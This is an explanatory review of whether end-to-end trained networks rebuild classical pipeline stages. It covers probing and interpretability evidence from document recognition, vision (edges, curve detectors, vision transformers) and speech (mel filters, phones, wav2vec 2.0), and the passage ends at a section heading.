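# Whether end-to-end trained networks rediscover the pipeline stages they replaced

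## Pipelines, end-to-end networks and what rediscovery would mean

Engineers have used two main approaches to build systems that recognize text or speech, translate, or drive. A pipeline is a chain of separately designed stages, each passing a defined output to the next. For example, a text-recognition pipeline may split a page into lines, split the lines into characters, and then combine the characters into words. An end-to-end network is a single neural network whose parts are trained together from one training signal, usually using examples that pair inputs with the desired final outputs but don't label the steps in between. End-to-end networks have replaced pipelines in much of vision, speech and language processing, and in some driving systems. Researchers have since looked inside these networks for the old stages. Rediscovery means that a network develops a stage engineers once built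 by hand, although nobody designed the network to contain it.

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes the document readers of its day as chains of four modules. A field locator finds the region that matters, such as the amount on a cheque. A segmenter cuts the region into images of single characters, and a recogniser scores the possible characters for each image. A postprocessor, usually built on a statistical grammar, then picks the best string the grammar allows.

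Cutting the text into characters caused much of the trouble, because it is hard to tell where a character ends before identifying it. The standard method therefore made far too many candidate cuts and kept the combination whose pieces the recogniser scored best. This meant the recogniser had to handle badly cut pieces, and somebody had to label those for training, even when it was unclear whether the right half of a sliced 4 should count as a 1 or as no character at all. Engineers also tuned each module separately and adjusted the assembled chain by hand, which LeCun and colleagues call "almost certainly suboptimal". As a compromise, they kept the modules but trained them all to reduce one overall error. A cheque reader of this kind went into commercial use and read several million cheques a day.

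Shi, Bai and Yao (2015), in *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network for Image-based Sequence Recognition*, dropped the cutting stage. Their network takes the image of one word, cropped from a photograph, and treats it as a row of narrow columns. For each column it outputs a probability for every letter and for a "blank". A fixed rule turns a string of column labels into a word by merging repeats and then deleting blanks, so that "--hh-e-l-ll-oo--" collapses to "hello". The probability of a word is a sum over every string that collapses to it:

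p(word | image) = Σ p(string | image), over all strings that collapse to the word

Training raises this sum for the correct word. Since the sum covers every possible placement of the letters, nobody has to mark where the h stops and the e begins. The training set was 8 million synthetic word images, each paired only with its spelling.

Handwriting recognition followed a similar course over larger and larger units. *Joint Line Segmentation and Transcription for End-to-End Handwritten Paragraph Recognition* (2016) reports that line segmentation could move inside the network, as character and then word segmentation had before it. *SPAN* (2021) describes a network that learns from paragraph transcripts without line breaks. Separate language models have remained in use longer. *Handwritten Text Recognition* (Garrido-Munoz, Rios-Vila and Calvo-Zaragoza, 2025) sets out the older formulation, in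 which the recogniser picks the text y that maximises P(x | y) × P(y). The first factor measures how well the text explains the image x, and the second, which comes from a separate language model, measures how likely the text is regardless of the image. An end-to-end network can estimate P(y | x) directly, but the same survey cites a comparison in which the best single-line recognisers still used an explicit language model.

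Whole pages were harder still for end-to-end networks. According to Alibaba's *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026), pipelines held the top three places on OmniDocBench v1.6, a benchmark for turning page images into structured text, until a single network with 0.8 billion parameters scored 96.58. Even this network depended partly on the older design, because its training labels for real pages came from two existing document parsers, one of them a pipeline.

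Other fields also used pipelines. In classical vision, hand-written routines extracted edges and other local features, grouped them into contours or parts, and passed the result to a classifier that labelled the object. Speech recognisers measured the frequencies in short slices of sound, matched them to phones (individual speech sounds), looked up phone sequences in a pronouncing dictionary, and used a language model to choose among candidate sentences. Language software tagged each word with its part of speech and parsed the sentence into a grammatical tree. Later stages identified names, who did what to whom, and which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). Driving systems located lanes and other road users, planned a path, and steered along it.

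The usual argument against such pipelines is that information gets lost between stages. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, argue that a hand-designed interface can fail to pass on information that a later module needs. Their own network goes from camera pixels to a trajectory for the car, though the 2020 version is also designed to output lane boundaries, as one of the old stages did. They accept that people can no longer follow in detail how the system reaches its output. Much of the interest in rediscovery comes from this loss, because an engineer who could find the old stages inside the network would recover some of the ability to inspect it.

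### Layers, activations and training by gradient

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer takes the list from the layer before, forms many weighted sums of it, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer's list is the network's answer. The list a layer produces for a given input is that layer's activation, and each position in the list is a neuron. Because the list is a vector, it also has directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons.

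The weights start out more or less random. Training compares the network's answer with the desired one and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the loss E. For each weight w, the gradient ∂E/∂w gives the effect of a small change in w on the loss, and the training procedure moves the weight a small step the other way:

w ← w − ε · ∂E/∂w

Here ε sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes all the gradients in one pass from output to input, and the procedure repeats over many examples. The early layers are therefore corrected only through the final loss, and nobody specifies what the fifth layer should represent. If it contains an edge detector or something like a part-of-speech tag, that feature either helped lower the loss or arose as a by-product. Much of the later argument is about how to tell these two cases apart.

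### The tools for looking inside

The most common tool is the probe, a small classifier or regressor trained on the activations of a finished network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the set-up with two functions. The network f maps an input x to an output y, and f_l(x) is its activation at layer l. The probe g maps f_l(x) to some property z, such as a word's part of speech, while the network's weights stay frozen. If g predicts z well on new examples, z is decodable from layer l.

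A probe is itself a learner, however, and may owe its score to its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one each time the word occurs, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising words one at a time. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

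selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

One of their probes, a linear one, scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points.

A researcher can't tell from either figure whether the network uses the property. That takes a causal intervention, which means changing or deleting part of the activation, letting the rest of the calculation run, and comparing the output with the original. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) do this by deletion in *Amnesic Probing*. They train a linear probe for a property, remove the directions it relies on from the activations, and repeat with a new probe until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measure how much worse the network does at its original task. Because deleting any directions may do harm, they compare the damage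 with that from deleting an equal number of random directions.

Probes and deletions of this kind find only what the researcher thought to label. Examining a network neuron by neuron avoids that limit, but single neurons often respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is that networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo this mixing. It has a very wide middle layer and learns to reproduce the first network's activations while keeping nearly all of its middle units at zero. Each middle unit then stands for one entry in a large learned dictionary of features, and people (or other models) work out afterwards what each entry responds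 to.

The reconstruction loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers ran GPT-4 on the output of a 16-million-entry dictionary. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. A feature missing from the dictionary may therefore still be present in the network.

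A circuit is a set of features, together with the weights between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. Olah and colleagues describe one in which a unit that detects cars takes input from units that detect wheels and windows. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a relative of the sparse autoencoder to build circuits for language models out of sparse features. They test these circuits by changing one feature, and later features and the output mostly change as the circuit predicts.

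### Four claims that "rediscovery" can mean

People who write that a network has rediscovered a stage may have any of four things in mind:

- The stage's information is decodable from the activations.
- The outputs of several stages become decodable in the classical order, with early stages in early layers and later ones further on.
- The network uses the information, so that changing it changes the output.
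- A distinct part of the network computes the stage's output and supplies it to the rest.

Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. A network could use part-of-speech information without ever having it in the classical order. Writers most often skip the gap between decoding and use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a language model that refuses certain requests. A successful probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. An intervention that changes how often the model refuses supports a causal claim, but only under the conditions tested, and it leaves open whether the researcher has found the mechanism or merely one place where intervening has an effect. The claim about a distinct part therefore needs something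 like a circuit, and evidence that other parts are not doing the same work, as well as a successful deletion.

A made-up network shows how much the claims can differ. Suppose it sorts hotel reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and its activation for each word is two numbers. "Spotless" is (+2, −1), "filthy" is (−2, −1) and "room" is (0, +1). Every layer copies both numbers unchanged. The last step adds up the first numbers across the review and answers "favourable" if the total is above zero. The second number happens to be +1 for nouns and −1 for everything else.

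A probe for nouns would score 100% on this network. Its selectivity would also be high, because no linear probe could memorise random tags for thousands of words from two numbers. But nouns are equally decodable at every layer, so no order of stages appears. Setting the second number to zero throughout changes no review's label, so the network does not use it. No part of the network computes it either, because it is supplied with each word at the input.

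Networks can encode information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of that information came from word vectors already trained on other text.

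### Three views

Some researchers hold that networks rebuild the old stages. The title of Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, is the best-known statement of this view. The evidence is that information about each stage can be decoded from the layers of one language network, in the same order as the pipeline. Others accept that the information is there, and perhaps that the network uses it, but deny that it forms a pipeline, because it may be spread over many layers or settle in a different order from one sentence to the next. A third view is that networks often solve the task in some other way, and the classical stage is either missing or unused. Sharkey and colleagues collect examples, including image networks that rely on texture where people rely on shape, and a small network that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) with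 Fourier transforms. The views conflict as general accounts of what training produces, but each could be right about a different network, or about a different stage of the same one.

Much of the evidence in language and speech comes from networks that are end-to-end only in a loose sense. BERT, a language network from Google, learned by predicting hidden words and judging whether one sentence followed another. Most of the speech networks that researchers probe learned in a similar way, by predicting hidden stretches of sound. People call these networks end-to-end because one overall loss trains all the weights and nobody labels tags or phones. But this training doesn't teach them a finished task, as training a document reader to produce transcripts does. Guessing a missing word is easier for a network that registers whether a noun or a verb would fit the gap, so this training probably rewards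 something close to part-of-speech tagging more directly than training to sort hotel reviews would.

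## The case for rediscovery in vision: edges, curves, parts and objects

Vision provides the oldest evidence, and some of the most detailed, that end-to-end networks rebuild the stages they replaced. For years before 2012, most systems that recognised objects or matched photographs began with a hand-written descriptor, a routine that turns a patch of pixels into a list of numbers describing its edges. SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) and HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) were two of the most widely used.

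### How SIFT and HOG work

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, break both descriptors into the same steps:

1. At each pixel, subtract the brightness of the pixel on the left from that of the pixel on the right, and do the same vertically. The two differences make up the gradient, an arrow that points towards the brighter side of an edge and is longer where the change is sharper.
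2. Sort the gradients into bins by direction. SIFT has 8 bins, 45° apart, and HOG has 18, 20° apart.
3. Divide the patch into small square cells and add up the bins within each cell, which gives a histogram of edge directions.
4. Group the cells into blocks, 4 × 4 for SIFT and 2 × 2 for HOG.
5. Normalise each block by dividing its numbers by their overall length (the square root of the sum of their squares), and cap the resulting values at 0.2.

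The pooling in step 3 lets an edge shift by a pixel or two without changing the result much. Normalising removes most of the effect of contrast. A SIFT block becomes 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers.

The two descriptors differ most in the binning. SIFT shares each gradient between the two nearest bins. If θ is the angle in degrees between the gradient g and the direction of bin k, the bin receives

h_k = ‖g‖ × max(0, 1 − θ/45)

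where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. A gradient of length 10 pointing at 27° therefore adds 4 to the 0° bin and 6 to the 45° bin. HOG, in the version that Mahendran and Vedaldi use, gives all 10 to the nearest bin, the one at 20°.

Nearly all of this fits into a convolutional network, the kind that dominated vision after 2012. Such a network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Measuring the gradient along a given direction takes one 3 × 3 filter, and pooling and grouping take a few more with fixed weights. Normalising a block is a special case of a layer that convolutional networks of the time already had. Only the binning causes trouble. A standard network can come close to SIFT's rule with

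h_k ∝ max(0, ⟨g, u_k⟩ − a‖g‖), with a = cos(360°/K)

where K is the number of bins, u_k is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of bin k, and ⟨g, u_k⟩ is the part of the gradient that lies along it. Taking the maximum with zero is an ordinary network operation. But the amount subtracted grows with the gradient, whereas an ordinary unit subtracts a fixed amount. Mahendran and Vedaldi added custom components for such steps, and their two networks then gave the same numbers as a standard software library's versions of SIFT and HOG (apart from four texture values in HOG, which they left out).

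So a convolutional network can implement the old stage with almost no modification, though this doesn't show that training would produce it. Mahendran and Vedaldi also point out that the filters in their rebuilt descriptors are much sparser and simpler than learned ones. A SIFT filter is mostly zeros, while a learned filter can weigh every pixel in its window and, beyond the first layer, every feature from the previous layer.

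### Learned edges and object detectors, 2012 to 2014

AlexNet's success in 2012 started the move away from hand-written descriptors. This convolutional network learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images, with the class labels as its only training signal. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* describes them as detectors for edges at various angles, stripes of various widths, and blobs that contrast one colour with its opposite.

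The edge filters do roughly the same job as the directional filters in SIFT and HOG. The colour blobs have no counterpart in either, since both descriptors record only gradients. AlexNet learned its filters in training, but some of its other similarities to SIFT come from pooling and normalisation, which its designers built in by hand.

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, saved copies of an AlexNet-type network during training. The first-layer filters already looked much like their final versions after 15,000 of 305,000 training steps, or about three passes through the data. They also used each layer's activations to classify a separate set of photographs. At step 15,000 the first layer scored 24.3%, about the same as at the end of training (24.4%), while the top layer scored 61.3% and ended at 74.3%. They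 concluded that the layers of such a network settle in order, from the bottom up.

A network's resemblance to an edge detector is weak evidence that it can do a descriptor's job, so a direct comparison with SIFT was informative. In *Descriptor Matching with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fischer, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2014) compared them on the task SIFT was designed for, finding the same spot in two pictures of one scene. They applied six kinds of distortion, such as rotation, zoom and blur, to 16 photographs to make 400 pairs. A standard routine picked out regions in both pictures, every method described the same regions, and the program matched the regions with the most similar descriptions. The researchers expected a network trained to tell object classes apart to do poorly, because it might discard the fine detail that matching needs.

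The ImageNet-trained network beat SIFT on every distortion except blur. A second network did better still and narrowly beat SIFT on blur too. It was trained without object labels, to recognise 16,000 small image patches under random distortions, including blur. On average, the networks' lead over SIFT was about as large as SIFT's lead over comparing raw pixels. SIFT was faster on an ordinary processor, taking about 3 milliseconds per image, compared with 11 for the ImageNet-trained network and 38 for the second.

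This shows that trained networks contain descriptions good enough to replace the old stage, but it reveals little about whether the networks compute them the same way. Fischer and colleagues took their features from the fourth layer, well past the edge filters, and the features' lead over SIFT suggests that they hold more information than a histogram of edge directions.

The last stage of the pipeline, where a classifier names the object, also seemed to have a counterpart in trained networks. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, examined convolutional networks trained to label whole scenes, with no labels for objects or their locations. They found units that detected objects typical of the scenes, and a single pass through the network could both name the scene and locate objects in it. Detecting objects is clearly useful for this task, since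 the objects in a room are good evidence of what kind of room it is.

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether a network keeps one unit per object, as such findings can suggest. They argued that a true cat detector would respond to nearly all cats and little else, while a unit whose ten strongest responses are all to cats might still miss most other cats. Among the 256 filters in their network's fifth layer, they found filters close to this standard for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. To reach 90% of its full performance, a simple classifier needed 15 filters for people, 20 for cats, and 100 each for cows and sofas. Their network had learned from object labels rather than scenes, so the result doesn't directly contradict Zhou and colleagues, but it suggests that for most objects, the network's counterpart to an object detector is a pattern across dozens of units.

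### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Edges and objects are the two ends of the classical vision pipeline. The most thorough study of what lies between them concerns InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in an early layer called 3b. They chose curves as a modest step up from edges, which most researchers already accepted as real features of such networks.

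Each of the ten neurons responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, and less as the curve turns away from it. When the researchers generated images to excite a neuron as much as possible, they got curves every time, even when they also optimized for variety. As they rotated a photograph of a curve, the response passed from one neuron to the next. Simple drawings of curves could raise a neuron's response up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and their colour made little difference.

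Results on ordinary photographs were less clear. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand for one of the neurons, without seeing how strongly it had responded to each. The strongest responses were to curves at the expected orientation. But the neuron responded positively in only about 11% of cases, most of those responses were weak, and many of the weak ones came from images that Cammarata hadn't labelled as curves. Weighted by response size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. The researchers attributed much of the rest to faint curves that the labelling had missed, and showed such curves in many of the images. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the neurons' responses by several standard deviations.

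The ten neurons also left some orientations uncovered. This seemed to be partly explained by "double curve" neurons, each of which responds to curves at two quite different angles. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and recovered curve features that fill several of the gaps. The autoencoder split one double-curve neuron mainly into two ordinary curve features and a leftover double one, which shrank as Gorton made the autoencoder sparser. Gorton presents these as early examples rather than a systematic survey, but they suggest that the network has a more complete family of curve detectors than single neurons show, with some detectors stored across several neurons.

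### Reading the curve circuit and rebuilding it

These detectors sit only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers can trace how the network builds them. The first layers contain Gabor filters, which respond to short light and dark stripes at a given angle. Later units combine these into fragments of lines, then into full lines and small curves, and finally into the curve detectors of layer 3b.

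Olah and colleagues show in detail how a 5 × 5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation. The positive weights form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The later neuron therefore responds when short pieces of curve, each at about the right angle, lie along the path of a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so a curve bending the wrong way suppresses the response. The other curve detectors use rotated versions of the same pattern.

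It is easy to invent a plausible explanation for a set of weights after seeing them, so the group tested theirs by trying to write a working curve detector by hand, which should be possible if they had understood the method correctly. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, there were around 50,000 weights, and the person who set them did not look at the original network's values. The task was manageable largely because the rotated copies of the detector share one design.

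*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) found that the hand-written neurons approximate the natural ones on drawn curves across a range of sizes and orientations. Shah notes that, unlike the originals, they did not cope with varied colours and textures. The group had evidently understood the geometry of the computation, but the trained network also contains something that keeps its curve detectors working on real photographs. Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

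Of all the evidence from vision, the curve detectors come closest to showing that a distinct part of the network computes a stage's output and supplies it to the rest. The next layer uses them to build detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. *Curve Detectors* describes finding curves in natural images as a hard and arguably unsolved problem in classical computer vision, so the network did not simply rediscover a method that engineers already had. It shares with the older systems only the category of curves, and perhaps the general plan of building large shapes from small edges.

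Neighbouring layers contain features that the older pipelines lacked. Olah and colleagues describe neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of their window and smooth texture on the other. These neurons puzzled the researchers at first, but they are a useful clue to an object's boundary, especially when the background is out of focus. The group found both these neurons and the curve detectors in several other image networks.

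### Cars and dogs from their parts

In higher layers, InceptionV1 assembles objects from parts in a way familiar from classical vision systems. The car detector, a neuron in the middle layer 4c, combines the outputs of detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels, and its weights also encode where those parts should be. Windows near the top of the neuron's receptive field increase its activation, as do wheels near the bottom.

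The next layer looks much less like a pipeline. InceptionV1 spreads the car score over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of passing it on as a single output. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves neurons, and that later layers can still separate the two because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place. So the network has a recognisable car-detecting stage in only one layer, and someone who examined only the one after it would find no car detector.

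Dog-head detectors are a second case, and the group also tested whether they affect the network's output. Over several layers, InceptionV1 keeps separate sets of neurons for heads facing left and heads facing right. Each set suppresses the other, and both then feed into neurons that respond to heads facing either way. Olah reports that when the group removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right, so the detector was contributing to classification.

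It is harder to say how typical these circuits are. By mid-2020 the group felt that they understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. Most of the rest were in the deeper layers, where the network detects parts and objects. Researchers also disagree about how to describe the deeper features. A unit that seems to detect dogs may really respond to fur, and some researchers hold that such networks depend mainly on texture.

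### Boundaries and depth in a vision transformer

The design of convolutional networks partly guarantees that simple local features come first, because each unit in an early layer takes input from only a small region of the image. Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many uses, don't have this limit. They divide the image into square patches, keep a vector for each, and use an operation called attention that can carry information between any two patches in every layer. If edges still come before larger structures in vision transformers, small input regions can't fully explain the order.

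In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) looked for that order in ViT-B/16, a 12-layer vision transformer trained only to classify photographs. One linear probe predicted whether a patch contained a boundary that human annotators had marked. Another estimated how far away the patch's contents were, using indoor scenes with measured depths. Sanghavi scored the boundary probe by average precision (AP), where a perfect probe gets 1 and random guessing gets about 0.34. As a control, Sanghavi used the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights.

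| Layer | Boundary AP, trained network | Boundary AP, random weights | Depth error, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input to the first layer) | 0.456 | 0.392 | 1.13 m |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.597 | 1.08 m |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.875 m |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.878 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.875 m |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.99 m |

The control network, with random weights, already reaches an AP of about 0.60, so training added about 0.23 at layers 5 and 6. By the last layer, this gap has almost disappeared. For depth, the random network's error at layer 8 was 1.12 m, compared with 0.875 m for the trained one. A random network can do this well partly because it has information about where each patch lies, and in indoor photographs things near the bottom of the picture tend to be closer.

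Sanghavi concludes that boundaries peak at layers 5 to 6 and depth at layer 8, and compares this with the progression in the primate visual cortex. The peaks are poor evidence for that order, because the depth error is the same at layers 5 and 8 to the precision reported, and a larger, nonlinear probe did best on depth at layer 6 and on boundaries at layers 6 and 7. The early layers are better evidence, since by layer 3 the boundary score had made about 96% of its total rise and the depth error only about a fifth of its total fall. Boundaries do seem to become readable first, but perhaps by only a layer or two.

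Sanghavi also deleted from the activations the single direction that the depth probe read. This raised the probe's error by between 49% and 165%, depending on the layer, whereas deleting a random direction made little difference at most layers. Sanghavi acknowledges that this tested only the effect on the probe, and says that a full causal claim would need an intervention on the network's classifications.

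In a second experiment, Sanghavi took 20 pairs of images with very different depths, swapped the depth component at one layer, and let the remaining layers run. A swap at layer 8 kept 76% of its effect at layer 9 and 18% at layer 12, while a swap at layer 1 kept only 12% at layer 2. Sanghavi takes the fading to mean that each layer partly recomputes depth. It could also mean that later probes read depth from a different direction, in which case the swapped information might still be there. Both experiments measured what a probe could read, so neither shows that ViT-B/16 uses depth to classify photographs.

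### What 6,600 features in vision transformers look like

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a broader search that used sparse autoencoders instead of probes and covered every layer of three vision transformers. One was trained on class labels, one (CLIP) on matching images with captions, and one (DINOv2) on images alone. The researchers inspected 200 features per layer and described about 6,600 in all.

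They found broadly the old progression, with colours and lines dominating the early layers and parts and whole objects becoming common later. The second layer of the label-trained network contains curve detectors that together cover the full range of angles, much as in InceptionV1. A feature in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of many animals.

Some early features instead reflect the network's architecture. One detector for L-shaped corners responds only when the corner lines up with the grid of patches, not when it falls across several of them. Other features respond to a position in the image regardless of its content. A classical pipeline would need neither a corner detector tied to a patch grid nor learned features for position.

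The study also tested whether its features affect the network's answers, which Sanghavi's experiments did not. For a given image, the researchers kept the features that seemed to matter most to the correct class and set the others to typical values. In the label-trained network, the chosen features preserved 94.1% of the class score, averaged over circuits of different sizes, compared with 30.2% for features chosen at random. Removing the chosen features instead lowered the score by 99.6%, but removing random features also lowered it by 78.1%, so this test distinguished the two less well. These figures support the claim that the network uses many of the features people can describe, but they aren't specific to curves, boundaries or any other classical stage.

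Training does not necessarily build the layers in order from simple to complex. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tracked sparse features across layers and over the course of training. Deeper layers settled earlier and more firmly than shallow ones. Features that changed layers did so mostly early in training, and more often moved towards the input than away from it. Agrawal and colleagues had found the opposite order in their convolutional network, but they measured how useful each layer was to a classifier, while Järve and colleagues followed individual features in the one vector that summarises the whole image.

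In the 2025 study, the researchers and 16 non-specialists rated how easy features and single neurons were to interpret, without knowing which was which. Features scored higher than neurons at every layer, but their scores were generally lower in the middle of the network than at either end. Many middle-layer features represented things like the narrow space between two objects, or a vanishing point. The middle stages of a classical pipeline combine edges into contours and parts. The forehead detector fits that description well enough, but a detector for the gap between two objects doesn't match any stage that engineers had built.

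## The case for rediscovery in speech: sound features, phones and words

Speech allows a stricter comparison than vision because the old recognisers worked with a fixed set of symbols. Their central unit was the phone, a single speech sound. "Bought" has six letters but three phones: a b, a vowel and a t. Phoneticians have labelled hours of recordings phone by phone, so researchers can check any layer of a network against those labels.

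A classical recogniser first measured how much energy the sound had in each of several frequency bands. The standard settings, according to *End-to-End Speech Recognition From the Raw Waveform* (2018), are 40 bands and a window of 25 milliseconds that moves forward 10 milliseconds at a time. Engineers spaced the bands on the mel scale, which imitates human hearing by dividing low frequencies more finely than high ones. A common formula converts a frequency f, in hertz, to mels:

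m = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700)

Going from 100 to 200 Hz adds about 133 mels, while going from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz adds only about 24.

An acoustic model then scored how well each slice of sound matched each phone, and the pronunciation dictionary and language model turned those scores into a sentence. The dictionaries could be large. *Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (Belinkov, Ali and Glass, 2019) used an English one that spells more than 152,000 words with 40 phones.

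An end-to-end recogniser converts speech to spelled text without phone labels or a pronunciation dictionary. Belinkov and Glass (2017) reasoned in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that it would still need something like phones. To write "bought", for example, it has to learn that the g is silent.

### Learned filters and the mel scale

In *Fully Convolutional Speech Recognition*, Zeghidour, Xu and colleagues (2018) replaced the mel bands with filters learned from the raw waveform, starting from random values. The frequencies at which the trained filters responded most were spaced roughly logarithmically, like the mel scale, but with noticeably more filters at low frequencies. The spacing was similar on two datasets and with either 40 or 80 filters. Using 40 learned filters cut the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share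 of the words spoken) from 11.92% to 11.24% on noisy speech, but made almost no difference on clean speech. The group concluded that the mel scale is not the best one for recognition.

However, the designers had already built much of the old stage into the network. Each filter covered 25 milliseconds, and the network squared the filters' output, smoothed it, sampled it every 10 milliseconds and took the logarithm, much as a mel filterbank does. Training therefore found the spacing of the bands within a design that already measured energy in bands.

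*Learning Filterbanks from Raw Speech for Phone Recognition* (2017) also started its filters at mel values, so any later resemblance to the mel scale is weak evidence of rediscovery. *Low-Level Physiological Implications of End-to-End Learning of Speech Recognition* (2022) started filters on several other scales, and the filters that respond to narrow bands still moved towards the mel scale during training.

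### Phones inside a recogniser

Belinkov and Glass looked for phones in DeepSpeech2, a recogniser that turns spectrograms (the energy at each frequency over time) into letters. It has two convolutional layers followed by seven recurrent layers, which carry information forwards and backwards along the recording. It was trained with the same rule for merging repeated letters and deleting blanks as Shi, Bai and Yao's word-image reader.

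The researchers trained a small probe on each layer to name the phone at each moment. They used 60 phone labels from TIMIT, a collection of English recordings that people divided into phones by hand. Always guessing the most common phone would score 7.25%. The probe on the best recurrent layer, the fifth, scored 33.67%.

But phone accuracy did not rise steadily from layer to layer. A probe on the spectrogram itself did fairly well. Accuracy improved after the first convolution, dropped sharply after the second, then rose through the recurrent layers up to the fifth and fell again after it. Even the fifth recurrent layer was worse than the spectrogram for most kinds of sound. The clearest exception was affricates such as the "ch" in "church", which may need more context because they combine two sounds.

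Some of the drop came from the set-up, because each convolution halved the number of time steps, which gave the probe fewer examples and coarser timing. Keeping all the time steps made the drop milder in the recurrent layers but didn't remove it. So phones can be decoded from DeepSpeech2, but much of that information was already in its input, and most of its layers don't make it easier to decode.

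Belinkov and Glass suggest that the higher layers keep less local detail and more of the longer-range information needed for spelling. Consistent with this, a smaller version of the network transcribed speech less accurately, with a word error rate of 15% compared with 12%, but its best recurrent layer scored higher on phones, at 37.77%.

With Ali, they later found much the same rises and falls in an Arabic recogniser. They also tested whether the last layer had switched from representing phones to representing letters. On one English dataset, phone accuracy fell by 5.49% and letter accuracy by 4.35%, in relative terms, from the second-to-last layer to the last, so a switch to letters can explain only part of the drop in phone accuracy.

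Li, Yuan and Lee (2019), in *What does a network layer hear?*, instead turned the activations of a recogniser back into audio. The speaker's individual voice and the background noise gradually faded in the audio from deeper layers. This is consistent with the layers moving from representing the sound towards representing the words, but it doesn't show that phones are a step in between.

### The discrete units of wav2vec 2.0

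Recognisers like DeepSpeech2 get some help with phones from their training transcripts, because alphabetic spelling is a rough record of speech sounds. Networks that learn from recordings alone get no such help. The best known is wav2vec 2.0 (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), which was trained on up to 53,000 hours of audiobooks without transcripts.

The model's convolutional layers produce a vector about every 20 milliseconds. Training hides roughly half of these vectors from a transformer, which infers the missing stretches from the surrounding sound. Another part of the network assigns each vector to a discrete unit by choosing one of 320 entries from each of two lists, which allows 102,400 combinations. For each hidden step, the model must identify the correct unit among 100 wrong ones from elsewhere in the same recording. It learns the units and the prediction task together.

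Baevski and colleagues then ran the network on TIMIT and counted how often each unit coincided with each phone:

P(phone | unit) = times the unit coincides with the phone ÷ times the unit occurs

Many units specialised in particular phones, and many others in silence, which makes up 22% of the labelled recordings. Unlike a classical recogniser, the network therefore has no single symbol for each phone. The use of discrete units was also a design choice made before training, so the network learned only what the units stand for.

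The network's spelling mistakes are further evidence. After fine-tuning (further training) on ten minutes of transcribed speech, it had a word error rate of 38.3% without a language model. It wrote "coud" for "could" and "now" for "know", as someone might who knew the sounds of English but not its spelling. Other mistakes, such as "wil" for "will", may instead come from the rule that merges repeated letters. Adding a language model cut the error rate to about 5%. After fine-tuning on 960 hours of transcribed speech, the network had an error rate of 2.1% without a language model and 1.6% with one, so by then it had learned most of what the dictionary and language model used to supply.

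### Where wav2vec 2.0 holds phones and words

*Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021) used two statistical measures instead of trained probes to compare the layers of wav2vec 2.0.

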